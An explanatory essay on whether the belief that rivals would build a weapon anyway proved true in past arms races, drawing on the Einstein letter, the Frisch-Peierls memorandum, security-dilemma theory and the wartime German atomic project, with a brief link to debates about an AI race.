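# Did the belief that rivals would build it anyway prove true in past weapons races?

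## What the claim says and how it can be tested

The racing argument is that we should build a dangerous technology quickly because a rival will otherwise have it first. Scientists and officials have used it to justify atomic and hydrogen bombs, bombers, missiles and biological weapons. Part of it is a prediction about what the rival will do, and historians can now check much of that prediction against the record for the last century's weapons programmes.

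An early use of the argument dates from 2 August 1939, a month before war began in Europe. In his *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939), Einstein reported that physicists would probably soon set up a chain reaction in uranium, in which each splitting atom causes others to split. He called extremely powerful bombs "conceivable – though much less certain", and said they might prove too heavy to carry by air. According to Lipscombe's *Einstein Feared a Nazi Atom Bomb* (2019), the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had composed the letter with help from two compatriots, Edward Teller and Eugene Wigner, and Einstein signed it. Einstein asked for a person to keep the government in touch with the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and money to speed up experiments, but he did not ask for a bomb.

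Einstein mentioned Germany only in the letter's last paragraph. He wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that the son of a senior German official worked at a Berlin institute where physicists were repeating some of the American experiments. This passage only hints that Germans were doing similar research, and the Library of Congress (2020) also reads it as a hint. Alexander Sachs, the economist who took the letter to the White House that October, later recalled that Roosevelt thought its purpose was to stop the Nazis from blowing America up.

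In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, gave a much fuller version of the claim. In *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (Frisch and Peierls, 1940), they told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would be enough for a bomb. They had no information that anyone else had thought of this, but the theoretical data were all in print, so they thought Germany might well be working on the same weapon. They argued that no shelter would protect against it and that the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb. Separating the uranium would take at least several months, so they warned that a country that waited until it knew Germany had the bomb would start too late.

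### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, this reasoning runs as follows:

1. The rival can build the weapon.
2. The rival will build it, whatever we do.
3. It would be very bad for the rival to have it first.
4. If we build it, we prevent that outcome or soften it.

The conclusion is that we should build the weapon quickly. People now draw the same conclusion about artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes a common belief in the United States that a race with China is already under way. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also uses the term "the racing argument", and replies that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and will race only if they believe that others will.

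The inevitability premise is that a rival will build the weapon whatever we do. It contains two claims. The first is that a rival programme exists or will exist. The second is that this programme would go ahead at about the same pace if we did nothing. People who use the argument usually offer evidence for the first claim and assume the second.

Frisch and Peierls thought it possible that nobody in Germany had yet seen the connection between separating uranium and making a bomb. They asked the government to keep their memorandum secret because a rumour "may set a German scientist thinking along the right lines" and so start the German programme that the British work was meant to answer.

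A small calculation shows why independence matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI* (artificial general intelligence), set out the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. A state gets 4 points if it alone races, 3 if neither side does, 2 if both do and 0 if only the rival does. If racing means building the weapon, building looks like the better choice whatever the rival does, because it brings 4 points instead of 3 when the rival holds back and 2 instead of 0 when the rival builds. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, and it seems to make the rival's plans irrelevant.

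That reasoning holds the rival's choice fixed while we change ours. Suppose instead that the rival will certainly build the weapon if we do, and will build it with probability *q* if we do not. Building then brings us 2 points, while holding back brings 3 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 2 whenever *q* is below one third. The one-third threshold depends on these point values, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum chose only to show a ranking. Any values in the same order give a threshold, and when *q* is below it, restraint is better even for a state that cares only about itself.

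In these terms, the inevitability premise is that *q* is close to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it were certain that its opponent would race no matter what, because they think no state is ever in that position. The historical cases offer a way to check whether states have faced such opponents.

### Four possible outcomes

The premise contains two claims, so it can fail in more than one way. The table lists the four outcomes used to grade each case.

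| Outcome | What was true of the rival | What this means for the inevitability premise |
|---|---|---|
| No programme of the feared kind | It may have done research, but it was not making a serious effort to build the weapon | False |
| A programme much smaller or later than feared | It was building the weapon, but in far smaller numbers or years behind the forecast | False in the form that justified the response |
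| A real and independent programme | It would have gone ahead at about the same pace without ours | True |
| A real but provoked programme | It started, enlarged or sped up its programme because of ours, or because of what it believed about ours | Right that the programme existed, wrong that it would have come whatever we did |

A programme can be partly independent and partly provoked. A government may decide to build a weapon for its own reasons, then double the budget after learning what the other side is doing. In that case the rival provoked only the faster pace, but pace is often what the racing argument is about. States also react to what they believe about their rivals, so even a false rumour of a weapons programme can provoke one. A long contest may need different grades for different periods.

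The fact that both sides ended up with a weapon does not show that the rival would have built it anyway. History shows what the rival did after we built the weapon, whereas *q* concerns what it would have done if we had not, and the two can differ greatly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its atomic bomb so quickly without secrets stolen from the American project. If that is right, the Soviet test of 1949 is poor evidence for what Soviet physicists would have achieved by then on their own.

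The date and the identity of the rival matter too. Frisch and Peierls feared a German bomb during the war, and a Soviet bomb four years after the war does not confirm that fear. Rivalry is a reason to hurry only if the rival would have the weapon soon. The claim that somebody would have built it eventually is weaker, and though it is probably true of most weapons, it gives little reason to hurry.

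A rival that never built a weapon may have been ready to build it but given up because the other side was too far ahead. Its failure to build the weapon therefore counts against the premise that rivals would build it anyway only if there is some evidence of why it held back.

### The security dilemma

One weapons programme most often provokes another through what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so the other responds in kind. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, traces the dilemma to the lack of any authority that could enforce agreements between states. For example, two states, A and B, might each have 100 missiles and no wish for war. A's generals worry that a surprise attack would destroy most of their missiles, so A builds another 100 to be sure that enough would survive. B's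 planners can count the new missiles but cannot see A's motive, and 200 missiles might be enough to destroy all of B's in a single attack, so B builds 200 more. A now faces 300 missiles instead of 100, and its generals take B's build-up as proof that they were right to worry.

If A's generals had said at the start that B would expand its force whatever A did, events would seem to have proved them right, even though B in the example did so only in response to A. A's leaders would find it very hard to see that they had caused the expansion. Jervis points out that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and behaviour alone rarely shows which. He adds that if states could tell from behaviour that they were in a security dilemma, they would presumably try to deal with it. Historians have to look in the archives for what the rival's leaders feared and wanted in order to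 judge how the rival would have reacted if the state had behaved differently.

Two cautions from the same article apply to any case graded as provoked. Some rivals want to expand, and restraint towards them is dangerous. In what Jervis calls "deep" security dilemmas, both sides would settle for safety but neither can achieve it, perhaps because the technology favours whoever moves first or because one side feels secure only when it is stronger. A provoked programme is therefore one that our actions helped to cause, but restraint may still have been impractical for the people in charge, and the rival might not have matched it.

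### Judging a fear by what people knew

A belief about a rival can be judged ex ante, by what people knew when they made the decision, or ex post, by what historians know now. The two judgments often differ. In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls had good reason to fear a German bomb. Germany had excellent physicists and controlled uranium mines, and two German chemists had published the discovery of fission, the splitting of the uranium atom, only the year before. But in June 1942 Germany decided against an all-out effort to build a bomb. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says that the American scientists were "surely right" to press for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, but that the fear that drove them was mistaken.

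A decision under uncertainty depends on how bad each possible error would be as well as how likely it is. Jervis makes the same allowance for Cold War leaders, who had ambiguous evidence and faced severe consequences if they wrongly believed that the other side was not hostile. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been a catastrophe, even a modest chance of one justified a good deal of work. But because a modest chance was enough, the work is not evidence of whether the danger was real. Frisch and Peierls would have written the same memorandum whether or not Germany had a programme, since they had no information either way.

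Einstein later judged his own part using knowledge that nobody could have had in 1939. He told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would not succeed, "I would never have lifted a finger", as Lipscombe quotes him.

Some beliefs at the time were wrong for reasons unrelated to German secrecy. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, notes that Frisch and Peierls put the critical mass, the smallest amount of uranium-235 that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, at roughly 600 grams. The modern figure is about 46 kilograms, more than seventy times as much. They also thought a uranium separation plant could be small enough to escape attention. Both beliefs made a hidden German bomb look easier to build than it was, though they rested on the best estimates two very able physicists could make.

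An ex ante judgement should also consider what people could have found out. Frisch and Peierls suggested looking into the working of uranium mines under German control, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, a Munich professor who had invented what they considered the best separation method. People may have a reasonable fear based on the evidence they have, yet be unreasonable in not looking for better evidence. A fear that is reasonable one year may also be much less so three years later, when new information has come in and the programme it justified has grown too large to stop easily.

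### The cases

The historical test draws on several episodes. The first two are the wartime fear of a German atomic bomb and the development of the Soviet atomic and hydrogen bombs. The next are the "bomber gap" and the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers and then in intercontinental missiles. Another is Biopreparat, part of the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew after the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty bans such weapons but has no inspection system, and this time Soviet leaders were the ones who assumed that their rival would cheat. The last case is gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties and could make a virus more transmissible or more harmful. It is the least like an arms race, but it shows that the argument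 is also made outside declared weapons work.

In each of these cases, decision-makers or scientists cited a rival when they argued for going ahead, so there is a definite prediction to compare with the record. The cases are useful for finding false alarms, in which people believed in a rival programme that did not exist, but they are a poor guide to how often states fail to notice a real programme, because people do not make the racing argument unless they suspect a rival.

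## Four views of what past weapons races show

Historians, strategists and former officials have drawn different lessons from these cases. Some conclude that the rival program often did not exist. Others hold that the fear was sound, or at least prudent given the stakes. Scholars of the security dilemma think believing in a race helped to start one. Critics of weapons bureaucracies think people at home used the rival mainly to justify work they already wanted to do. These are claims about causes, and each, if true, should be supported by different evidence in the archives.

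### The rival was often imaginary

Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl make this case in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that defends the American scientists' choice in 1942. They call a rushed effort to get a weapon first a "sprint", and they warn against "mistaken sprints", in which a country rushes although its rival does not. Their examples are the American atomic bomb project of the Second World War and the American missile programme of the late 1950s. Both times, they argue, some of the country's ablest people believed they were racing a powerful totalitarian enemy that was making no comparable effort. The rush produced the weapons sooner, and several people who had urged it later regretted it deeply.

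Daniel Ellsberg worked during the missile scare at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In a 2018 interview with The Real News Network, he rejected the suggestion that the American bomb project had begun with intelligence about a German one. He said the scientists had only an assumption, which was plausible but wrong. He also said that the true number of Soviet missiles, once satellites had revealed it, ruled out a Soviet plan to dominate the world. Americans had treated the supposed missiles as evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted, so the overestimate had supported a mistaken view of Soviet aims.

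Belfield and Ruhl think fears about rivals' weapons programs have been false often enough that a government should gather good intelligence and listen to its dissenters before it sprints. Their view is more modest than it first appears, because they accept that the atomic scientists acted reasonably on what they knew, that some sprints are justified, and that some mistaken ones do no great harm.

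They partly blamed biases that make people see threats where none exist. Jervis (1968), in *Hypotheses on Misperception*, had described how decision-makers tend to fit new information into what they already believe, especially when the information is ambiguous and they are confident in the belief. He cited an experiment in which people took longer to recognise playing cards whose suit colours were reversed, and sometimes mistook them for normal cards. Likewise, an analyst who expects to find a missile programme will need a lot of evidence to notice that there isn't one.

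But Jervis warned against calling such people irrational. A belief that later proves wrong may have had at least as much evidence behind it at the time as the correct one. The same stubbornness can produce a false alarm or a correct one. Churchill was right about the Nazi threat, though he did not weigh each Nazi action with an open mind either.

Two American examples cannot establish how often such fears are false. The view would be weakened if most feared programmes turned out to be real and about as large as people feared. It would also be weakened if governments missed real programmes as often as they raised false alarms, because that would suggest that intelligence work is difficult, not that governments lean towards fear.

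### The fear was sound, or at least prudent

Albert Wohlstetter, another RAND strategist, thought that the errors ran in both directions. He wrote in 1974 that American officials "sometimes overestimate, and sometimes underestimate, and sometimes even get it right". *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) reports the same pattern for biological weapons, where American intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet programme.

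Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021), in *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities*, build on Wohlstetter's work. They dispute the belief that American weapons programmes trigger Soviet and Russian ones, which then lead to more American weapons. They reason that if this were true, American restraint should have led to restraint in return, but they found no evidence that it did. They quote Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, who told Congress in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." They also cite Franklin Miller, a former Pentagon and White House official, who told them that the United States had taken the multiple warheads off its land-based missiles and that Moscow had not followed.

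The study draws on documents and on interviews with more than a dozen former senior officials, many of whom had run or defended the programmes in question, so their agreement is not surprising. One of the study's examples also proves less than Trachtenberg and colleagues suppose. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary under President Reagan, argued that when the United States froze its Minuteman missile silos at 1,000, it gave Soviet planners a fixed number of targets to build against and so helped fuel their build-up. If Perle is right, American restraint did not calm the Soviet Union, but the Soviet force still depended on what the United States did, whereas the inevitability premise requires that the Soviet Union would have built it either way. Trachtenberg and colleagues do not deny that the two sides influenced each other, only that the influence usually worked as critics of American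 programmes describe.

Gray (1982) takes a similar position in *Understanding the Arms Race*. He agrees with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misleads as much as it informs, but describes each superpower as almost desperately attentive to the other's weapons.

Defenders of the hydrogen bomb were the plainest in claiming that the weapon would be built anyway. In an October 1945 letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi, quoted in *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989), Edward Teller wrote that if the weapon was possible, "it is out of our powers to prevent it". The US Joint Chiefs of Staff later told President Truman that an American decision to abstain "will not prevent the development of such a weapon elsewhere". McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, quoted the Joint Chiefs' paper in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and judged that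 Truman had chosen rightly on the evidence before him. But Teller conceded in his letter that people could delay the bomb by some years, which is a large part of what opponents of a race usually hope for.

A more cautious version of the argument requires only a chance that the rival has a programme. Let *p* be that chance, *H* the harm of holding back if the rival has a programme, and *R* the harm of racing if it has none. Racing has the lower expected harm when *p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently when *p* > *R* ÷ (*R* + *H*). If holding back against a real programme would do nine times as much harm as racing against none, any chance above one in ten justifies racing.

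The answer depends on what people count in *H* and *R*. Lewis Strauss, an atomic energy commissioner who campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, set *H* very high because he thought a late start would have left the country at the mercy of the Soviet Union. Bundy called this "almost surely nonsense", since the United States would have had time to catch up. But he thought any president would have suffered severe political damage if the United States had chosen to abstain and the Soviet Union had then seemed to pull ahead. Political damage to a president is not the same as national defeat and should not be counted as if it were. *R* is easy to underestimate because it includes both the money wasted on a false alarm and any rival programme that the alarm provokes.

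A rival may also be building weapons but pose less of a threat than people fear. The Soviet Union did build up its missiles in the 1970s. According to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, Americans assessed this as an attempt to gain the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. The resulting sense of vulnerability, which the title indicates was mistaken, largely caused the American build-up that followed.

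Evidence that a rival could have built a weapon and did not, or cut back when the other side did, would count against the claim that rivals build regardless. The cautious version, that the risk of a rival building was worth guarding against, is harder to refute because evidence about the rival can't settle it. Historians would have to show that falling behind for a time would have done little harm, or that the government could have waited safely for better information.

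### The belief helped to make itself true

Brown and Perle had in mind a rival that takes advantage of restraint. The spiral model, which Jervis set out in a 1976 book, assumes instead that the rival is afraid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the model as explaining how states that want only security can still fuel competition and strain their relations.

Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contrast the spiral model with its opposite, the deterrence model. Both attribute wars to governments that wrongly expect their policies to make a rival comply. In the spiral model, a government threatens a rival that is already afraid, while in the deterrence model it offers concessions to one that reads them as weakness and demands more. A policy that prevents war in one model can therefore cause it in the other, so the right policy depends on what kind of rival a government faces. Glaser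 (2024) makes the same distinction in *Fear Factor*, an article on China and Russia. He writes that the usual advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it, but that an insecure state presents policymakers with the security dilemma.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* argues that the danger of a spiral depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether offensive weapons look different from defensive ones. If defence is easier, a state can answer 100 new missiles with a smaller number of its own. If defensive weapons look different, it may see that it doesn't need to answer at all. The imaginary missile race between A and B in the previous section was a bad case on both counts, because a first strike could disarm the victim and neither side could tell what the other's missiles were for.

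Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, described action and reaction mathematically in work published in 1960. According to the encyclopedia entry *arms race*, each side's increase in arms in his model depends on the rival's increase in the period before. If each side adds 80 missiles for every 100 the other has just added, the increases shrink from 100 to 80 to 64 and the race dies down. If each adds 120 for every 100, the increases grow from 100 to 120 to 144, and in the model the race speeds up until the two sides can no longer sustain it and go to war. Richardson's model has states react automatically, but later theorists added what leaders believe about each other, which explains how the mere belief in a race can start one.

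Jervis wrote in 2001 that if the Cold War was a spiral of this kind, historians should find that leaders on both sides were preoccupied with defence and regretted the conflict. They should also find that leaders looked for ways out but worried that being reasonable would look weak, and suspected that friendly gestures were meant to lull them. The Soviet evidence he cites is mixed. In 1957 Khrushchev told a closed party meeting that "short-sighted policies" had driven Turkey and Iran to side with the United States and Britain, which fits a self-defeating search for security. But Khrushchev never addressed whether the Soviet Union would have settled for less. And in 1946 Maxim Litvinov, a former Soviet foreign minister, had privately told an American reporter that Western concessions would only lead to further demands.

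Jervis himself doubted that the model fitted the Cold War as a whole. In 1968 he complained that earlier spiral theorists had assumed, with little or no evidence, that the Soviet Union was content with the existing order and acted aggressively only out of fear. He thought they disagreed with supporters of deterrence essentially because the two groups perceived Soviet intentions differently. In 2001 he concluded that the Cold War had elements of a deep security dilemma but that its root cause was a clash of social systems. Jervis acknowledges in *Psychology and Security* that he gave different answers to the question over the years.

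However, a clash of social systems does not show whether a rival would have built a particular weapon anyway. Two states can be enemies because of their beliefs and still build a particular bomb only because the other is building it. The evidence for each weapon is in the rival's own papers. If its leaders approved the programme before they knew or suspected anything about ours, or kept it at full size after they learned that ours had ended, we did not provoke it.

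### The rival was mainly a justification

Cross and Carus doubt that governments' beliefs about rivals were the main reason for many biological weapons programmes. They argue that influential scientists, including Frederick Banting, the co-discoverer of insulin, in Canada and George Merck in the United States, played a decisive part in creating some of them. These advocates saw that germs could in theory become weapons but had only vague ideas of how an army would use them, so some programmes had to look for a military purpose after they had begun. Cross and Carus write that American officials used poorly sourced reports of German work to justify a programme that those reports had not really caused.

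They find little evidence that the security dilemma explains past biological programmes, although their article contains some. They write that the Allied programmes of the Second World War were meant to allow retaliation if Germany used germ weapons, and that fear of an adversary's weapons motivated other states too, especially before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975. They also admit that in most cases nobody knows precisely why a state began its programme, because the decisions were secret. Their evidence supports the claim that a rival was seldom the only reason, but it does not show that rivals were unimportant.

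Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and later a senior Pentagon official, made a related argument about nuclear arms in his 1970 book *Race to Oblivion*, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*. He wrote that the technological side of the arms race had "a life of its own, almost independent of policy and politics". For example, engineers usually respond to the technical challenge of a new missile defence by designing a more complex and more deadly missile. York had also watched the American armed services compete to build six types of missile after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, though he thought three were enough.

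York acknowledged that the Soviet Union was sometimes the first to develop a weapon, but he wrote that the United States usually reacted so strongly that it was soon far ahead. In his account, a rival could start a round of the race, but American institutions did much to determine how far it went.

Ellsberg was harsher, telling The Real News Network that the Cold War had been, to a very large extent, a marketing campaign to win subsidies for the aerospace industry. He said Boeing and Lockheed could not survive on civilian sales after the war, so they lobbied for government orders and won a huge increase in 1947 and 1948. In his account, only the Soviet Union had enough targets to justify so large an air force. This gives the companies a motive and explains why the rival was convenient, but it does not show that Congress would have paid for the bombers without one.

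The order of events is probably the best test of whether fear of a rival influenced a weapons programme. If scientists and officials wanted the weapon before they had any report of a rival, and kept working on it after the reports proved false, the rival looks like an excuse. If they made no progress until an alarming report arrived, or if the programme shrank when the alarm passed, fear of the rival did influence the programme.

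### How far the views fit together

Several of these people hold more than one of the four views. Ellsberg thinks the rivals were imaginary and that industry profited from them. Bundy defended Truman's decision, but he traced the first pressure for the hydrogen bomb to scientific enthusiasts and their political allies. He also regretted that nobody had offered Truman a test ban as an alternative.

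A small extension of Richardson's arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose A adds 50 missiles a year for domestic reasons, plus half the number it believes B is adding. B adds 20 for reasons of its own, plus half the number A adds. A's intelligence service wrongly reports that B is adding 200 a year.

| Situation | A adds each year | B adds each year |
|---|---|---|
| A believes the false report of 200 | 50 + 100 = 150 | 20 + 75 = 95 |
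| A knows the true number | 50 + 30 = 80 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| A adds nothing | 0 | 20 |

When A believes the false report, B does have a programme, but it is less than half the size A fears, and most of it is a response to A. A third of A's programme has nothing to do with B. Someone who studied only one of these facts could defend any of the four views, depending on which one they studied.

The claim that rivals build regardless conflicts with the spiral model, because the same programme cannot be both largely independent of the other side and largely provoked by it. The claim fits well with the view that institutions drive weapons programmes, provided that the institutions are the rival's. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1995 study for the Pentagon which found that Soviet designers did respond to American technical advances, but that the number of Soviet weapons mainly reflected the defence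 industry's need for steady production. If Soviet factories had to keep producing whatever Washington did, the inevitability premise was true of those weapons, even if Soviet leaders were not planning a war.

Trachtenberg and colleagues also quote an official American history of the strategic arms competition up to 1972, in which Ernest May and three co-authors concluded that no "sweeping generalizations" about action-reaction cycles, inexorable Soviet designs or the momentum of technology held up when events were examined in detail. Trachtenberg and colleagues use the passage to argue against the spiral model, but it is equally an argument against the view that Soviet leaders simply followed a plan.

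### Suboptimal arming

Even a correct belief about a rival does not settle whether a state should race. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. He argues that if the state's situation requires more arms, arming is its best policy, even at the risk of provoking a war. He calls a build-up that poorly fits the situation suboptimal, and argues that the resulting race leaves the state less safe. A German-language summary from the Austrian Ministry of Defence notes that he sides neither with scholars who think arms races reduce security nor with those who think arms increase it by deterring attack.

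Belfield and Ruhl borrow the term "suboptimal" from Glaser, but a sprint based on a mistaken belief about a rival is not always suboptimal, because the state may need the weapon for another reason. A state can also judge its rival correctly and still respond badly, by choosing the wrong weapon or by building so many that the rival panics.

### The questions on which the views part

Most of the disagreement is about four questions that historians can ask of each case. For each view, the table gives the answers we would expect if that view were right.

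| Question | Rival often imaginary | Fear sound or prudent | Belief made itself true | Rival a justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the feared programme exist? | Often not, or not on the feared scale | Often enough to justify the fear | Yes, by the end | Sometimes, but it was not the main reason for ours |
| Was it independent? | There was often little to explain | Largely yes | Largely no | Yes, if the rival's own institutions drove it |
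| Could people have known the truth then? | Often, with better intelligence | Seldom with enough confidence to wait | Not easily, because fear and aggression look alike | Often, but few people had a reason to look |
| Did learning the truth change the decision? | It should have, if it came in time | Only if it removed the danger of coming second | Often too late, because the rival had begun to respond | Rarely |

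The last question needs the most care because there are several possible reasons for a programme to continue after the threat has gone. The threat may never have been the real motive, people may have found a new rival, or they may have spent too much to stop. Secrecy can also keep a programme going, because scientists who never hear that the rival has given up cannot act on the news.

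## The German atomic project and the Manhattan Project

During the Second World War, Germany researched uranium but never began an industrial programme to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, the American effort that built the first bombs with British help, moved from laboratory research to industrial production in the summer of 1942. Germany decided against that step at almost the same time, and neither side knew of the other's decision.

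### What Germany did

In April 1939, Abraham Esau, head of physics at the Reich Research Council, convened the first Uranium Club, a group of scientists who would explore the uses of nuclear fission. When war broke out, Karl Becker of the Army Ordnance Office took the club over for the army. Becker, a trained chemist, killed himself in April 1940 after the high command blamed his office for ammunition shortages. His successor, Emil Leeb, was a career soldier with no ties to science. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (2026), Popp, de Klerk and Reed hold these officials largely responsible for keeping the project small and academic.

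The club mainly tried to build a reactor, which its members called a "uranium machine". The design needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split uranium atoms more readily. In May 1940 Army Ordnance chose heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Germany controlled the only large plant that made it, in occupied Norway.

In December 1941, with the invasion of Russia in trouble, an order went out to stop research that would not produce results in time for use in the war. Army Ordnance reviewed the uranium work in February 1942. In its report, it praised the idea of making explosives from element 94, now called plutonium, which forms in a reactor when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. But Popp and colleagues found that the report's technical chapters, which drew on 140 secret reports, described no work on this idea. The army planned first to turn the reactor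 into a usable machine and then to consider military uses such as powering ships. It thought nobody could yet reliably assess the prospects for an explosive. The army then handed the project back to the Reich Research Council.

In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the Nobel laureate whose theory guided the reactor work, met Albert Speer, the armaments minister. According to Speer's memoirs, which Popp and colleagues cite, Speer concluded that a bomb was futile and only then started the V-2 rocket programme. Heisenberg, however, said after the war that the scientists had persuaded the authorities in spring 1942 that "it could be done", in Walker's paraphrase (*Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, 2024), and had received large funds for the first time. He added that they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men.

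The German uranium project's funds were large only by the standards of university physics. Popp and colleagues put its wartime budget at about 10 million marks, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. Heisenberg later guessed that nuclear research had cost only about 5 million. One of the American uranium plants used nearly $8 million worth of electricity between November 1943 and September 1945, about twice the cost of the whole German project at the 1940 exchange rate.

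### Whether the German scientists tried

Walker, the leading historian of the project, wrote that whether the German physicists tried to build atomic bombs "depends on the meaning of 'try'". The German state did not try in the sense of making a huge industrial effort, but he thought the scientists did try in the sense of working as hard as possible with the materials and resources they had.

Popp and colleagues agree with him about the state but not about the scientists. They point out that the Uranium Club did no work on splitting uranium-235 with fast neutrons, which is how a uranium bomb works. Heisenberg's description of a nuclear explosive took up half a page of a 42-page report on reactors, and it described a reactor running out of control. The club also passed up its best chance to study plutonium. Before reactors existed, only a cyclotron, a machine that fires accelerated particles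 at atoms, could make even tiny amounts. Germany had captured cyclotrons in Copenhagen and Paris, but Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Copenhagen machine to Germany, and the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept the club from using the one in Paris.

Walker had written that the chemist Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, did everything he could to produce and analyse plutonium. Popp and colleagues reply that Hahn's equipment could make only trillionths of a gram, far too little to detect by chemistry. Hahn therefore could not have succeeded, but he may still have tried.

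Other evidence makes the Germans look better informed. Wellerstein (2016), in *Historical thoughts on Michael Frayn’s Copenhagen*, notes that Army Ordnance estimated in 1942 that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of uranium-235. That range contains the modern figure for the critical mass, which Frisch and Peierls had greatly underestimated. But Popp and colleagues found no work on the physics of an explosive in the army's review, so the estimate may have been little more than a good guess.

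Both sides also rely on conversations that the British secretly recorded at Farm Hall, the English country house where they held ten German scientists for six months in 1945. When the prisoners heard about Hiroshima, Heisenberg doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb needed very little of it. Popp and colleagues see "almost unbelievable" ignorance in these conversations. Walker attributes much of the confusion to how little the first news reports revealed and to the scientists' desperate wish to believe that the Allies had not completely outdone them.

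At Farm Hall the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said the Germans had failed to build a bomb because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn immediately said he did not believe this, and Erich Bagge, one of the younger prisoners, said it was absurd to claim this of the whole group. Wellerstein reports that very few historians think the Germans deliberately avoided making a bomb, because there is no proof of it and the claim seems to date from the days after Hiroshima.

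On both Walker's account and that of Popp and colleagues, Germany had no programme of the kind the Allies feared, so the belief that a rival would build the bomb anyway was false in this case. The two accounts differ on how quickly Germany could have changed course. Walker's implies that the scientists mainly lacked an order and the money to carry it out, but if Popp and colleagues are right, the scientists would first have had to work out what to build.

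### How close Germany could have come

Popp and colleagues judged what was feasible by comparing the actual costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project with what Germany managed to put into the V-2. They considered uranium and plutonium separately because the two materials pose very different problems.

Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235. It is chemically almost identical to the rest, so a plant has to separate the two by a difference in mass of little more than 1 per cent. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost about $1.2 billion, or 3 billion marks at the 1940 exchange rate, which is 1.5 times the cost of the V-2 programme. By the end of 1945 they had enriched enough uranium for only three or four bombs. In Germany, plants of that size would also have been easy targets for Allied bombers.

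German scientists never came near this scale. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth first tried the separation tube invented by Klaus Clusius, the method Frisch and Peierls had considered best. They gave it up in autumn 1941 because it worked badly with uranium hexafluoride, the only practical gas containing uranium. They then turned to centrifuges, but shortages and air raids slowed the work, which never got past experiments. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of reach.

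Plutonium looked more promising because it is a different element from uranium, so chemists can separate the two. A reactor makes about three quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, so a 100-megawatt reactor would need 80 days to make the 6 kilograms for a bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The American plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, cost about $390 million, or just under a billion marks. That was half the cost of the V-2, so Germany could perhaps have afforded something similar.

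But Germany had very little time. German physicists learned in June 1940, from an article by two Americans, that element 94 (plutonium) forms from uranium. Popp and colleagues assume that Germany would have needed several bombs by the Normandy landings of June 1944, or by the end of that year at the latest, to change the course of the war. That left about four years, whereas the Allies took more than five to get from the Frisch-Peierls memorandum to their first test. The Germans would also have had to extract plutonium from intensely radioactive fuel, probably in caverns to protect the work from bombing. They were also very short of materials and equipment, as these figures from Popp and colleagues show.

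| Resource | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in a year | About 85 billion kWh (1943) | About 270 billion kWh (average for 1943–45) |
| Heavy water | About 1,400 kg in the last reactor experiment, in 1945 | About 6,300 kg in one 300-kilowatt reactor, in 1944 |
| Uranium metal | About 13,700 kg made during the whole war | About 100,000 kg in a single reactor at Oak Ridge |
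| Working cyclotrons in 1939 | None, apart from a very small accelerator in Bonn | Nine |

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany might just have been able to build a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive, coordinated project by about mid-1940. But Germany had just defeated France then and seemed to need no new weapon. They think the greatest obstacle was that no German wrote an equivalent of the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, which explained how a bomb would work and what it would do. Frisch and Peierls had worked this out in a few days, without any official request, and had trained under many of the same teachers as the members of the Uranium Club. Without such a document, German officials had no reason to commit large sums.

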